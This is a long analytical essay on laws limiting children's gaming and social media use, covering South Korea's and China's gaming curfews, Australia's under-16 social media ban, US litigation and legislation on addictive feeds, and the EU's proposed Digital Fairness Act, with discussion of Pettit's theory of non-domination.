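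On 30 August 2021, less than a week after South Korea announced the repeal of its curfew, the Chinese regulator cut children's gaming allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and official holidays. Xiao (2021), in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, points out that earlier shutdown laws in the two countries had not tried to stop children playing altogether on school days.

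Identity checks enforce the limits. The 2019 rule let people try a game for up to an hour without proving who they were. The 2021 rule ended this, so adults must also register under their real names. Companies must use an identification system that the regulator runs, according to Winston & Strawn's *China's limits on gaming time increases risks for companies outside of China*. Some companies have added facial recognition to catch children on adults' accounts, though the rule does not explicitly require it.

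Some of China's official reasons resemble those the South Korean judges gave. An official told the state news agency that minors are still developing and have poor self-control (Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021)). The regulator also said that many parents had found the 2019 limits too lenient. But a spokesperson tied the rule to "the cultivation of the younger generation in the era of national rejuvenation" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021)). National rejuvenation is the Communist Party's phrase for restoring China's greatness.

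The same regulator decides which games may be released, and two leaked documents from 2021 suggest what it wanted games to teach. *Chinese regulators warn devs over depictions of morality, gender, and history* (Kerr, 2021) describes a memo from a training course for developers, which said that games must convey "a correct set of values". The memo objected to letting players choose between good and evil, to characters whose gender is not immediately obvious, and to new versions of historical figures "with established narratives".

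The other document, a presentation described in Automaton's *Chinese game regulation* (2021), listed games that push players to spend money under the heading of values, along with "effeminate looking men" and Japanese anime culture. Random prizes were apparently classed as the same sort of problem as unmanly characters. Neither document is an official text, but both fit the spokesperson's remark and recall Zhdanov's instruction to Soviet writers to remould people's mentality. The limit on hours differs because it applies to every online game, whatever its story.

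### Whether children played less

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi et al., 2018) examines the South Korean curfew using a national survey of about 244,000 adolescents from 2011 to 2015. It compares changes among those aged 15 or below with changes among older teenagers, whom the curfew did not cover. In 2012 the younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the older group's, but by 2014 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The curfew had no measurable effect on internet addiction or on sleep, although increasing sleep was a main aim of the law. The survey relied on teenagers' own reports of their total internet use, so it could have missed a switch from games to videos, but the sleep result is hard to dismiss.

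China's rule is harder to study because companies hold the data. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) uses anonymous records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The records cover 7 billion hours of play and 2.4 billion player profiles in China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 limits began to 11 weeks after. The paper defines heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. On average, 0.77 percent of profiles played heavily in a given week before the limits and 0.88 percent afterwards.

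That is about a 14 percent increase in the odds. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a doubling would matter in practice. They do not think the limits backfired, because heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks. They also followed 10,000 players who had played every week of the period, and again found no reduction. When they repeated the main analysis around the stricter 2021 limits, heavy play rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent.

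The records do not show players' ages, which severely limits the finding. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4 percent of the heavy players in the Unity data, and all of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. An ordinary change in adults' habits could easily hide that drop. Unity's records also come mostly from small developers, who may have complied less than Tencent did, and children may have moved to their games. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation, a conclusion that seems a little stronger than the data allow.

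Later figures from the industry are very different. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7 percent by September 2021, and in 2022 an industry body linked to the regulator said that more than three-quarters of minors played for under three hours a week. Both had reasons to report success. Tencent's figure also depends on the age registered to each account, so a boy playing on his grandmother's account counts as an adult. The limits probably reduced play on children's own accounts at the largest companies, but nobody outside those companies can say how much children's total play fell.

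### Pettit's test

Philip Pettit is the philosopher most closely associated with non-domination, the ideal of not being subject to a power that can interfere at will. He argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that such a power makes people unfree even if its holder never uses it. His usual example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may leave the slave alone for years, but the slave still has to stay on his good side.

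Interference can also happen without domination. The sailors who tied Ulysses to the mast interfered with him, but on his own orders. A citizen can't give a government orders in this way, so Pettit asks whether citizens together control what it does. The government has to justify its decisions by interests that people share and can openly acknowledge. People need to be able to contest a decision before a body that might change it, and to remove those who rule. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he adds, as a rough test, that people should be able to regard a decision that goes against them as tough luck, and not as the work of a hostile will.

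South Korea's curfew meets these conditions fairly well. The government gave its reasons, the Constitutional Court heard a challenge from students and parents, and two of its nine judges publicly dissented. The National Assembly eventually repealed the curfew. Rulers could also be removed, as the same court showed when it upheld the impeachments of presidents in 2017 and 2025.

China's regulator also gave reasons, and cited what parents had told it. But no Chinese court can strike down such a rule as unconstitutional, and voters can't remove the party. When the leaked presentation circulated in 2021, posts about it disappeared from Chinese social media.

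The Chinese government sometimes retreats. In December 2023 the regulator published draft limits on spending in games, and the share prices of the big game companies fell sharply. The official in charge reportedly lost his post soon afterwards (Lim, 2024, *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games*), and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website in late January 2024. To Pettit, this would look like the kindly master in a new mood, because investors had frightened the government but players still had no way to make it listen. Shostakovich's music similarly returned to concert halls because Stalin made a telephone call.

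Someone who understands liberty as Berlin's negative liberty, the absence of interference, may find all this irrelevant, because at one in the morning neither a 14-year-old in Seoul nor one in Shanghai could log in to an online game. Pettit can explain why the Shanghai child's position is worse, but he can't do so by pointing to anything that happened that night.

If South Korea's Assembly had adopted China's limit of three hours a week after a proper debate, the limit would still have been far harsher than the curfew the Assembly repealed. If China had adopted South Korea's midnight curfew, children would have gained many hours of play but no more say over them. The severity of a restriction seems to depend on the rule, while the danger that it will grow or serve another purpose depends mostly on the power behind it. Pettit's conditions measure that danger much better than they measure severity.

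### A majority that can be contested

The South Korean case also shows a weakness in those conditions. Nobody under the curfew could vote. A child who was 12 when it began was 22 when the Assembly repealed it, so the repeal came too late for the people with the best reason to want it.

Because elections alone would let a majority dominate everyone else, Pettit wants individuals to be able to challenge decisions in forums that don't answer to the majority. South Korean students challenged the curfew in such a forum and lost. Pettit could fairly reply that a right to contest a decision is not a right to win, but then a rule can meet his conditions and still be oppressive. Mill's approach of barring even popular governments from making some decisions also seems necessary.

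Thomas Simpson makes a more radical objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that institutions restrain a government only because enough people are willing to defend them. But that many people could also unite to oppress a minority, and no further institution could stop them. Simpson concludes that nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes. His argument is hard to answer if non-domination has to be complete. But if it comes in degrees, people are still safer where oppressing them requires millions to cooperate than where a single official can do it by publishing a notice.

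Curfews for children are also a mild example of majority power, because everyone has been a child and every child outgrows the rule. Members of a religious minority cannot expect to outgrow a rule aimed at them, and neither can the people covered by Britain's generational tobacco ban.

### Identity checks after the curfew

A company can't exclude 15-year-olds without checking everyone's age. Kim and colleagues describe an extreme case in Thailand, which introduced a night-time limit for under-18s in 2003. Adults who wanted to play after 10 p.m. had to take an identity card and a photograph to a post office, but teenagers borrowed other people's identification.

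Critics of curfews fear that a system built to find children will later be used to watch adults. In 2014 a South Korean blogger warned that people might one day have to prove their identity just to use the internet. The curfew ended in 2021, but a separate law still requires identity checks for online games, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2025. *Minors' Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), by Open Net Korea, a digital rights group that opposes the checks, reports the majority's view that age limits cannot work without them and that a single check at registration is no great burden. According to the dissenting opinion, the checks create the possibility of surveillance and so discourage people from playing freely. The alternatives it proposed were to verify only name and age, or to check players only for games with a proven need for it.

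However, in 2012 the same court, the Constitutional Court of Korea, unanimously struck down a rule challenged by three individuals and the news company Media Today. From 2007, the rule had required South Koreans to verify their identity before posting comments on large websites. In 2011, hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users of a social network and web portal.

The dates do not fit the critics' story very well. South Korea's real-name rule for comments came four years before the curfew, and China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law required online services in general to register users' real names two years before the 2019 limits. Strict curfews were practical in both countries because identity systems already existed, though China's curfew made its system more thorough by abolishing guest accounts.

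The fear is still reasonable, because identity records can remain after the government changes. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a military decree put all South Korean media under army control. The Assembly voted the declaration down within hours. If it hadn't, the army would have had access to any identity records companies had kept, without needing a new law to collect them.

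### Australia's minimum age for social media

In Australia, the same problem now affects a much larger group of adults. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule applies at all hours, unlike a curfew, and leaves the product unchanged for everyone else, which laws on addictive feeds do not. It does not punish children or parents, but platforms face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about $34.8 million). In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum.

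The early evidence from Australia resembles South Korea's. The online safety regulator found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). But the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Most children who already had accounts either kept them or opened new ones. The regulator blames weak age checks and is investigating five platforms.

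Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents from before the rule until three months after it began. More than 85 percent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). Between 15 and 19 percent said they used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly at ages 14 and 15, did not change at 12 and 13, and rose among those over 16. Neither study can yet show whether the rule has achieved its aim of making children happier and helping them sleep better. The law may also mainly affect children who have never had an account, and that effect would take years to appear.

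The government compares its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink anyway, but few people think shops should therefore be allowed to sell them alcohol. The comparison helps explain why a rule can be worth having even when many people break it. It works less well for adults, because a barman who checks a driving licence doesn't keep a copy, while an online age check may.

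Two 15-year-olds, backed by a campaign group called the Digital Freedom Project, filed a challenge in Australia's High Court in November 2025, and the discussion site Reddit filed another in December. Australia has no national bill of rights, so both challenges rely on a freedom of political communication that the court has found implied in the constitution. Reddit also objected to intrusive checks on adults.

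Those checks vary in how much they reveal. A platform may guess a user's age from their past activity or from a selfie. If it guesses wrongly, an adult may have to send a document. The Australian law forbids platforms from making government identification the only option, and requires them to destroy information collected for an age check after using it. These safeguards work only if every contractor follows them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals.

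In one safer method, an independent service checks someone's age and issues a digital token that proves only that the holder is over 16. If the service never learns which site receives the token, and the site never learns the holder's name, an adult can post under a pseudonym much as before. China's arrangement is nearly the opposite, because the state runs the system that confirms who is playing.

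Even a well-designed token excludes adults who have no documents or suitable phone, and the rest must trust a process that few of them can inspect. A nurse who wants to write anonymously about her hospital may decide not to. The poor early results are likely to make this worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, reports that the government wants tougher enforcement, and a platform facing a fine of 99 million dollars has a strong incentive to ask more adults to prove their age.

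## Addictive feeds in American courts: product design and speech

Australia's minimum age keeps children off social media but does not change the product. In the United States, lawsuits and state laws have targeted the product, especially endless feeds tailored to what each user likes. The companies argue that a feed is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government restriction.

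### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said her addiction to the platforms had led to depression and suicidal thoughts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction case* (2026). Her lawyers said she began watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. The owners of Snapchat and TikTok settled before the trial.

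The case was about the platforms' features rather than the posts on them. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial* mentions endlessly scrolling feeds and autoplay, which starts the next video without the user asking. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content K.G.M. had seen.

K.G.M.'s lawyers relied heavily on the companies' own documents. In one exchange, a Meta employee called Instagram a drug and described the staff as "basically pushers". The exchange shows some employees' opinion of Instagram but doesn't establish how it affected K.G.M. The lawyers also cited Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which they said had found that parental supervision did little to limit compulsive use.

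Meta argued that the plaintiff's problems had other causes, including trouble at home. Google called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to The Independent's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial* (2026). They found that both companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so Meta could lose even if it was partly right about her home life. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial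 Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The verdict concerns one person and is little evidence of how these features affect the average teenager.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add protections for young users, which ended a separate trial and settled claims by nearly every state (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction*, 2026). About $5.3 billion of the payment depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures (Rao, *Meta will pay $18 billion for teen safety*, 2026). This condition fits Yudkowsky's argument about temptation, since a company that makes its product less tempting when its rivals do not may lose customers to them.

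### Products and posts

American law treats dangerous products differently from dangerous speech. The maker of a ladder that collapses usually has to pay for the injuries, while the publisher of a distressing novel does not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 further protects websites by generally preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users post.

A case about Snapchat shows how a claim can fall outside Section 230. In 2017 three young men died when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and many users believed the app rewarded going above 100. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let two families sue. It reasoned that Snapchat's owner could have made the filter safer without changing or removing anything its users had posted.

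In August 2026 the same court said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that fails to get a case dismissed may therefore have to go to trial before it can appeal on this point. Feeds are a harder case than the speed filter because a feed affects no one until it shows them somebody's post.

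### Violent video games and the First Amendment

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a 2005 California law that banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that video games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and that they also do so through the player's interaction. A state can protect children from harm, he wrote, but it has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

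California argued that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia replied that all good literature draws the reader in. His reply helps the platforms because it suggests that speech does not lose protection by being absorbing.

The California law singled out games for what they depicted, so it had to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. California's studies mostly found correlations between violent games and aggression, and its leading researcher admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects. Scalia also doubted that a state could punish people for conveying protected speech to children because their parents might disapprove. If feeds are speech, a law restricting them would face many of the same objections.

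### California's addictive feeds law

In 2024 California passed SB 976, which forbids platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to people they know to be under 18 unless a parent consents. The law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. It exempts search results and posts by creators the child has asked to see. If a parent allows an addictive feed, the default limit is an hour a day. From January 2027 platforms must apply the rules to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult.

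The definition does not mention whether a feed is endless. An endless feed that shows every child the same posts in the order they were posted is legal, but a list of ten videos chosen for a particular child is not.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the law. The Ninth Circuit largely ruled against NetChoice in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) wrote that an algorithm promoting a platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, while one that merely gives users what they appear to want probably is not. Since each platform's algorithm works differently, the companies had to bring their own cases, which Meta, TikTok and Google did that November.

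On 5 August 2026 a trial judge refused to suspend the law while those cases continue. He concluded in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) that the companies had not shown their personalised feeds to be expressive. He described such a feed as "merely a mirror" that reflects users' perceived interests back to them.

Meta's software estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end, then combines the estimates into a single score. Suppose an app gives one point for a like, three for a comment and two for finishing a video. If a girl has a 10 percent chance of liking a video, a 2 percent chance of commenting and a 60 percent chance of finishing it, the video's score is 0.1 + 0.06 + 1.2, or 1.36. The app shows her the videos with the highest scores.

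Davila gives the example of cat videos. A platform shows them to a user because similar users tend to finish them, not because its executives think cats are good animals. He contrasts this with content moderation, in which people write rules against things such as hate speech. Those rules express a moral judgment, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects it. SB 976 leaves platforms free to remove whatever they like.

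The companies replied that their employees design the software and choose its goals. Davila did not think that choosing to maximise engagement expressed any message about the posts. But the way the software scores reactions affects which posts people see. From 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including an angry face, as worth five likes. This favoured posts that provoked people, so the feed was not simply showing them their interests.

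Davila's test may also reward the wrong behaviour. A platform that slipped its owner's political opinions into children's feeds would have a stronger claim to free-speech protection than one that showed them only what they enjoyed. But the test has something in common with Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence. A company that doesn't care what fills the feed, as long as people keep watching, has a weak claim to be expressing a message.

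Davila found no protected expression, so he did not have to decide whether feeds harm children. If he had treated the feed as speech and the law as aimed at its content, California would have needed much stronger evidence, as it did in *Brown*. A court's decision about what counts as speech therefore helps determine how much evidence of harm the state needs.

The platforms have asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law. California told the court in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" (MediaPost, 2026, *California To Court*). A newer law, AB 1709, will restrict feeds and autoplay for under-16s from January 2027, with fines of up to $50,000 per affected child. Meta has sued to block it and thinks its own two-hour limit for teenagers is better (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*). TikTok and Google have sued too (Lecher, 2026,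 *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

### The same videos in a feed and in a list

Suppose a 14-year-old watches 40 videos about dieting in an endless personalised feed that plays them automatically, and she is still watching at two in the morning. A similar girl finds the same 40 videos in a list that ends, where she has to start each one herself. She watches six and goes to sleep. The videos are identical, so the difference in their sleep must come from how the app presents them. This is the best argument for treating a feed as a product, since a company could fix the problem without removing any videos.

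Suppose instead that both girls watch all 40 videos and both begin skipping meals. The videos then seem to be the cause, and a claim against the platform looks like a claim about what its users posted. A lawyer for the first girl could answer that she never searched for dieting, and that she paused on one video and the feed gave her 39 more. But then her complaint is about which videos the feed selected, and newspaper editors also select what to publish.

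Feeds need content to attract users, as the companies can also point out, but this doesn't show that the feed itself is harmless. A slot machine needs prizes to attract players, and its design can still harm them.

The two lists differ in whether they select videos for the viewer, whether they end, and whether they start the next video automatically. A limit on personalisation is harder to defend as a design rule than limits on endless scrolling and autoplay, because it changes which videos a child is likely to see, while the other limits leave the selection of videos alone. SB 976 mainly limits personalisation.

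During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of personalised ranking separately from that of endless scrolling. They moved thousands of consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram from the usual ranked feed to one in order of posting. Over three months, these people spent noticeably less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Although the experiment did not include children or test for addiction, it suggests that ranking keeps people on the platforms longer and that any rule about ranking would also affect the content they see.

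Children can still search for anything, which Davila gave as one reason SB 976 does not violate their right to receive information. YouTube and TikTok objected that search is not enough because they host so much content. YouTube has 20 billion videos, and a boy who has never heard of bouldering won't search for it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, thinks the ruling harms children's ability to find lawful content they enjoy. This is a real loss, though much smaller than losing access to the videos.

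### Why neutral rules guard against censorship

A law that restricts speech is more likely to survive in court if it is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what people say. Such a law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important purpose and fit that purpose reasonably closely. The idea is that an official who wants to silence critics gains little from a rule that also silences supporters. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point in 1949, when he wrote that officials who can apply a law to only a few people escape the political punishment they would face if it applied to everybody.

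The Ninth Circuit applied this distinction to SB 976's other provisions. The law makes children's accounts private by default, so that only people connected to a child can see the child's posts. The court upheld this provision because it applies to every message alike. But it blocked a rule against showing children how many likes a post has received. A platform could still show a child the post, and presumably say that other people had liked it, but not how many. The court held that the rule restricted a particular message and failed strict scrutiny, since California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families instead.

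Like counts are a standard example of addictive design, but a like count can also be a true statement. A rule that regulates design is therefore not necessarily content-neutral.

Neutral wording can also hide a law's political purpose from a court that looks only at the text. In 1934, when Senator Huey Long controlled Louisiana, the state taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax didn't mention opinions, but 12 of the 13 newspapers it covered opposed Long. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1936.

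Even a neutral rule can be unconstitutional if it forbids too much speech. The city of Ladue, Missouri, banned almost all signs at private homes, including a small one in Margaret Gilleo's window that called for peace in the Gulf. In 1994 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for her because the ban closed off a cheap and important way for people to speak. Its reasoning did not depend on whether the city favoured some messages over others.

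SB 976 has a milder version of this problem. It exempts posts by creators a child already follows, so a famous singer keeps her young audience while an unknown one loses the easiest way to reach strangers. In his order, Davila credits platforms with helping undiscovered singers become famous. However, both singers can still post, and any child can search for them. When Shostakovich's symphonies were banned, by contrast, people could not hear them in any concert hall.

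In a statement on its website, NetChoice calls SB 976 a "Censorship & Surveillance Law". The censorship charge seems weaker than the surveillance charge, because the law does not tell officials to judge any video. But a neutral rule about feeds still needs age checks, as a gaming curfew does. The trial court found in 2024 that software could estimate ages in the background without asking users for anything, but the software would still have to analyse what adults do.

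### A right to freedom from addiction

Some legal scholars would strengthen the case for such laws by recognising people's rights over their own minds. *Addiction and Liberty* (Lawrence, 2023) argues that the liberty the US Constitution protects includes freedom from addiction, which it describes in broad terms as a persistent, repetitive urge to do something harmful.

This right would apply first to governments. They could have to defend state lotteries that cause gambling addiction in court, and they would have to justify restricting addiction treatment. People could not use the right to sue a social media company directly, because American constitutional rights generally restrain only the state. But it would give legislatures a stronger reason for regulating a company that claims a right to free speech.

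The Supreme Court normally recognises new rights of this kind only if they have deep roots in American history. Lawrence points out that most states' constitutions banned lotteries through the nineteenth century, and that courts have long denied gambling First Amendment protection. This history gives some support to a right to be free from addiction, but people also opposed lotteries because they thought gambling sinful or the organisers corrupt, and a ban passed for those reasons is not good evidence of such a right.

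Proof is also a problem. Lawrence cites a survey in which about half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones, but many probably meant only that they used them more than they would like. K.G.M. persuaded a jury that she had suffered something much worse, and courts enforcing a constitutional right would need a way to distinguish the two.

*Cognitive Compelling Interests*, a later essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, examines how judges would decide when the state may override people's right to control their own minds, if such a right exists. Courts already accept that states have a compelling interest in children's psychological well-being and an important one in preventing drug use by schoolchildren. The essay considers whether these interests could extend to vulnerable adults, to addictive products other than drugs, or to the mental health of the whole public.

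Each extension would give the state more power, and it is hard to say where they would stop. The essay notes that an aggressive state might extend childhood to 25, when the brain is said to mature. It also speculates that neuroscience may one day show that a teacher's reprimand or a page-turning novel changes the brain in lasting, predictable ways. If a government may act against anything that changes minds for the worse, it could act against almost any book. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which concerned obscene films in a man's home, the Supreme Court wrote that the constitutional tradition "rebels at the thought of giving government the power to control men's minds".

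The essay's worry also applies in reverse, because a broad right over one's own mind might stop a state from protecting people against companies if courts treated every limit on a feed as interference with its users' thoughts. In the early twentieth century, American courts similarly used a broad freedom of contract to strike down labour laws, most famously a limit on bakers' hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905).

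One possible limit would let the state act only against conditions that doctors recognise as illnesses, which would take the decision away from politicians. But the American psychiatric manual did not list gambling or tobacco addiction until 1980, so this limit would have delayed reasonable laws. Worse, the same manual wrongly classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. Under a medical standard, the Weimar campaigners who wanted to restrict gay magazines could have claimed to be preventing illness.

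The state could avoid some of these problems by asserting a narrower interest in people's ability to stop. That interest would cover whether a girl can put her phone down when she wants to sleep, but not what she thinks about dieting or politics. The state would still have to show that a feature makes stopping difficult, since people also stay up late reading novels. Researchers could test this for an endless feed by giving some users a version that ends and asking whether they stopped when they had meant to.

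## The European Digital Fairness Act: bans, defaults and off switches

American courts have had to decide whether an endless feed is a product or speech. The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, treats such features mainly as commercial practices. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban some manipulative designs for everyone and others only for children. The act would also require companies to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use.

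The Act is not yet law. When EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reviewed the text, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, had not yet taken positions, and they can amend or reject it. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force. The Act is a single regulation that would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country had to write into its own law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would cover any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. It would also cover ordinary shops, so Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the title a misnomer.

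### What European law already forbids

The 2005 directive bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and its blacklist includes falsely telling customers that an offer is about to end. Some lawyers think it already goes further. In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira (2025) argue that the directive should prohibit addictive interfaces as a form of undue influence.

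The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 2024, forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate people through the design of their interfaces. The ban does not cover online shops that sell only their own goods, or practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through its addictive design (European Commission, 2026). The features at issue were endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog, 2026). TikTok could contest the finding before the Commission made a final decision.

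The Commission has also issued guidelines on children under the same Act. They advise platforms to turn off autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" by default, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and resets to zero if they miss one.

The case for a new law therefore rests partly on enforcement. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) acknowledges that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says it has still spread because regulators have to prove unfairness through a complicated legal assessment. She advises European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups.

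### Interfaces banned for everyone

Article 10(1) forbids traders from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Because the test is likelihood, a regulator would not need internal documents showing what the designers wanted. Needing such evidence was the difficulty with Klenk's account of manipulation. The wording also omits the threshold of significant harm found in Article 5 of the AI Act.

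Courts would still have to decide what counts as manipulation, which philosophers have not settled. A blacklist avoids this problem for the most common tricks by banning them in all circumstances. According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), its ten entries include fake notifications, repeated requests to reverse a decision, needlessly complicated ways of refusing, and pre-ticked boxes. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product has almost sold out.

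There is good evidence that some of these tricks work. In a study published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data protection plan that would cost money after a free trial. About 11 percent accepted when simply asked whether they wanted it, about 26 percent when refusing was slightly awkward, and about 42 percent when refusing meant getting through several screens and a confusing question. Tripling the price hardly changed how many accepted. Since the price is an obvious reason to refuse, this result roughly fits Douglas's test for mental interference.

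A second experiment found that messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sales, so false low-stock warnings may belong on the blacklist mainly because they are lies.

These bans restrict sellers while taking almost nothing away from buyers. An adult who wants the data protection plan can still get it, and hardly anyone wants a cancel button that is hard to find. The defence of the ban on subliminal advertising also applies here, and it is stronger because the banned techniques have measurable effects.

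### Loot boxes and limits for children

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal bans paid loot boxes in games for under-18s, along with features that let players pay to win or to progress. Companies may still sell loot boxes to adults if they disclose the odds, and every player must be able to disable them.

Games that price things in gems or coins would also have to show the price in real money. If a game is aimed at children, or the company knows that children use it, this currency would have to be off by default for them until a parent approves. A mother could allow her son to buy a costume with gems, but not a loot box. South Korea's curfew gave parents no say, whereas the proposal lets them decide whether their children can use in-game currency, but not whether they can buy loot boxes.

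None of these rules punishes a child or an adult player. Adults who enjoy the gamble can keep buying loot boxes, and those who regret it can remove them from the game. This off switch resembles Chapman's proposal to let smokers choose their own daily maximum, but it involves no licence or record of purchases. Its weakness is that players can presumably turn loot boxes back on, perhaps just when the urge returns.

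Rules for children also need some way to identify children. The proposal's ban on profile-based advertising to minors applies only if a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor, and it does not oblige the trader to process more personal data to find out. This makes the ban narrower than the headlines suggest, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, a separate law on children's online safety that the Commission proposed in September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

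### An off switch for adults

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act, on addictive design, states that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, the article covers features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". A company that should have foreseen this effect could not defend itself by saying it only meant to entertain people. Users must be able to turn such features off.

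Consumer law has traditionally dealt with purchases, and scrolling involves no purchase. The proposal therefore states that continuing to use a service is itself a "transactional decision". Sibony and colleagues regard this as a clarification of how authorities already read the 2005 directive, but it has large consequences. Under this rule, someone watching videos at two in the morning has made a decision that a trader might have distorted. A defender of the rule would call this realistic, since the company earns money from every extra minute. A critic of paternalism could answer that it makes how people spend their evenings a matter for the consumer authorities.

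There are at least three ways to deal with such a feature. The mildest is to let users turn it off. A second is to leave it off until the user turns it on. A third is to ban it, as a Dutch member of parliament has proposed for harmful addictive features on all digital platforms, according to Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026). Only the ban takes the feature away from adults who want it. Under the other two, the default setting determines whether the users who want the feature or those who don't have to change their settings.

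The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, which Domínguez de Olazábal finds hard to accept. Part of the reasoning seems to count against the features. If people value autoplay, most should be willing to click once to get it. If a company would lose a lot of money because users didn't click, some of its income depends on people who never chose the feature and don't miss it much.

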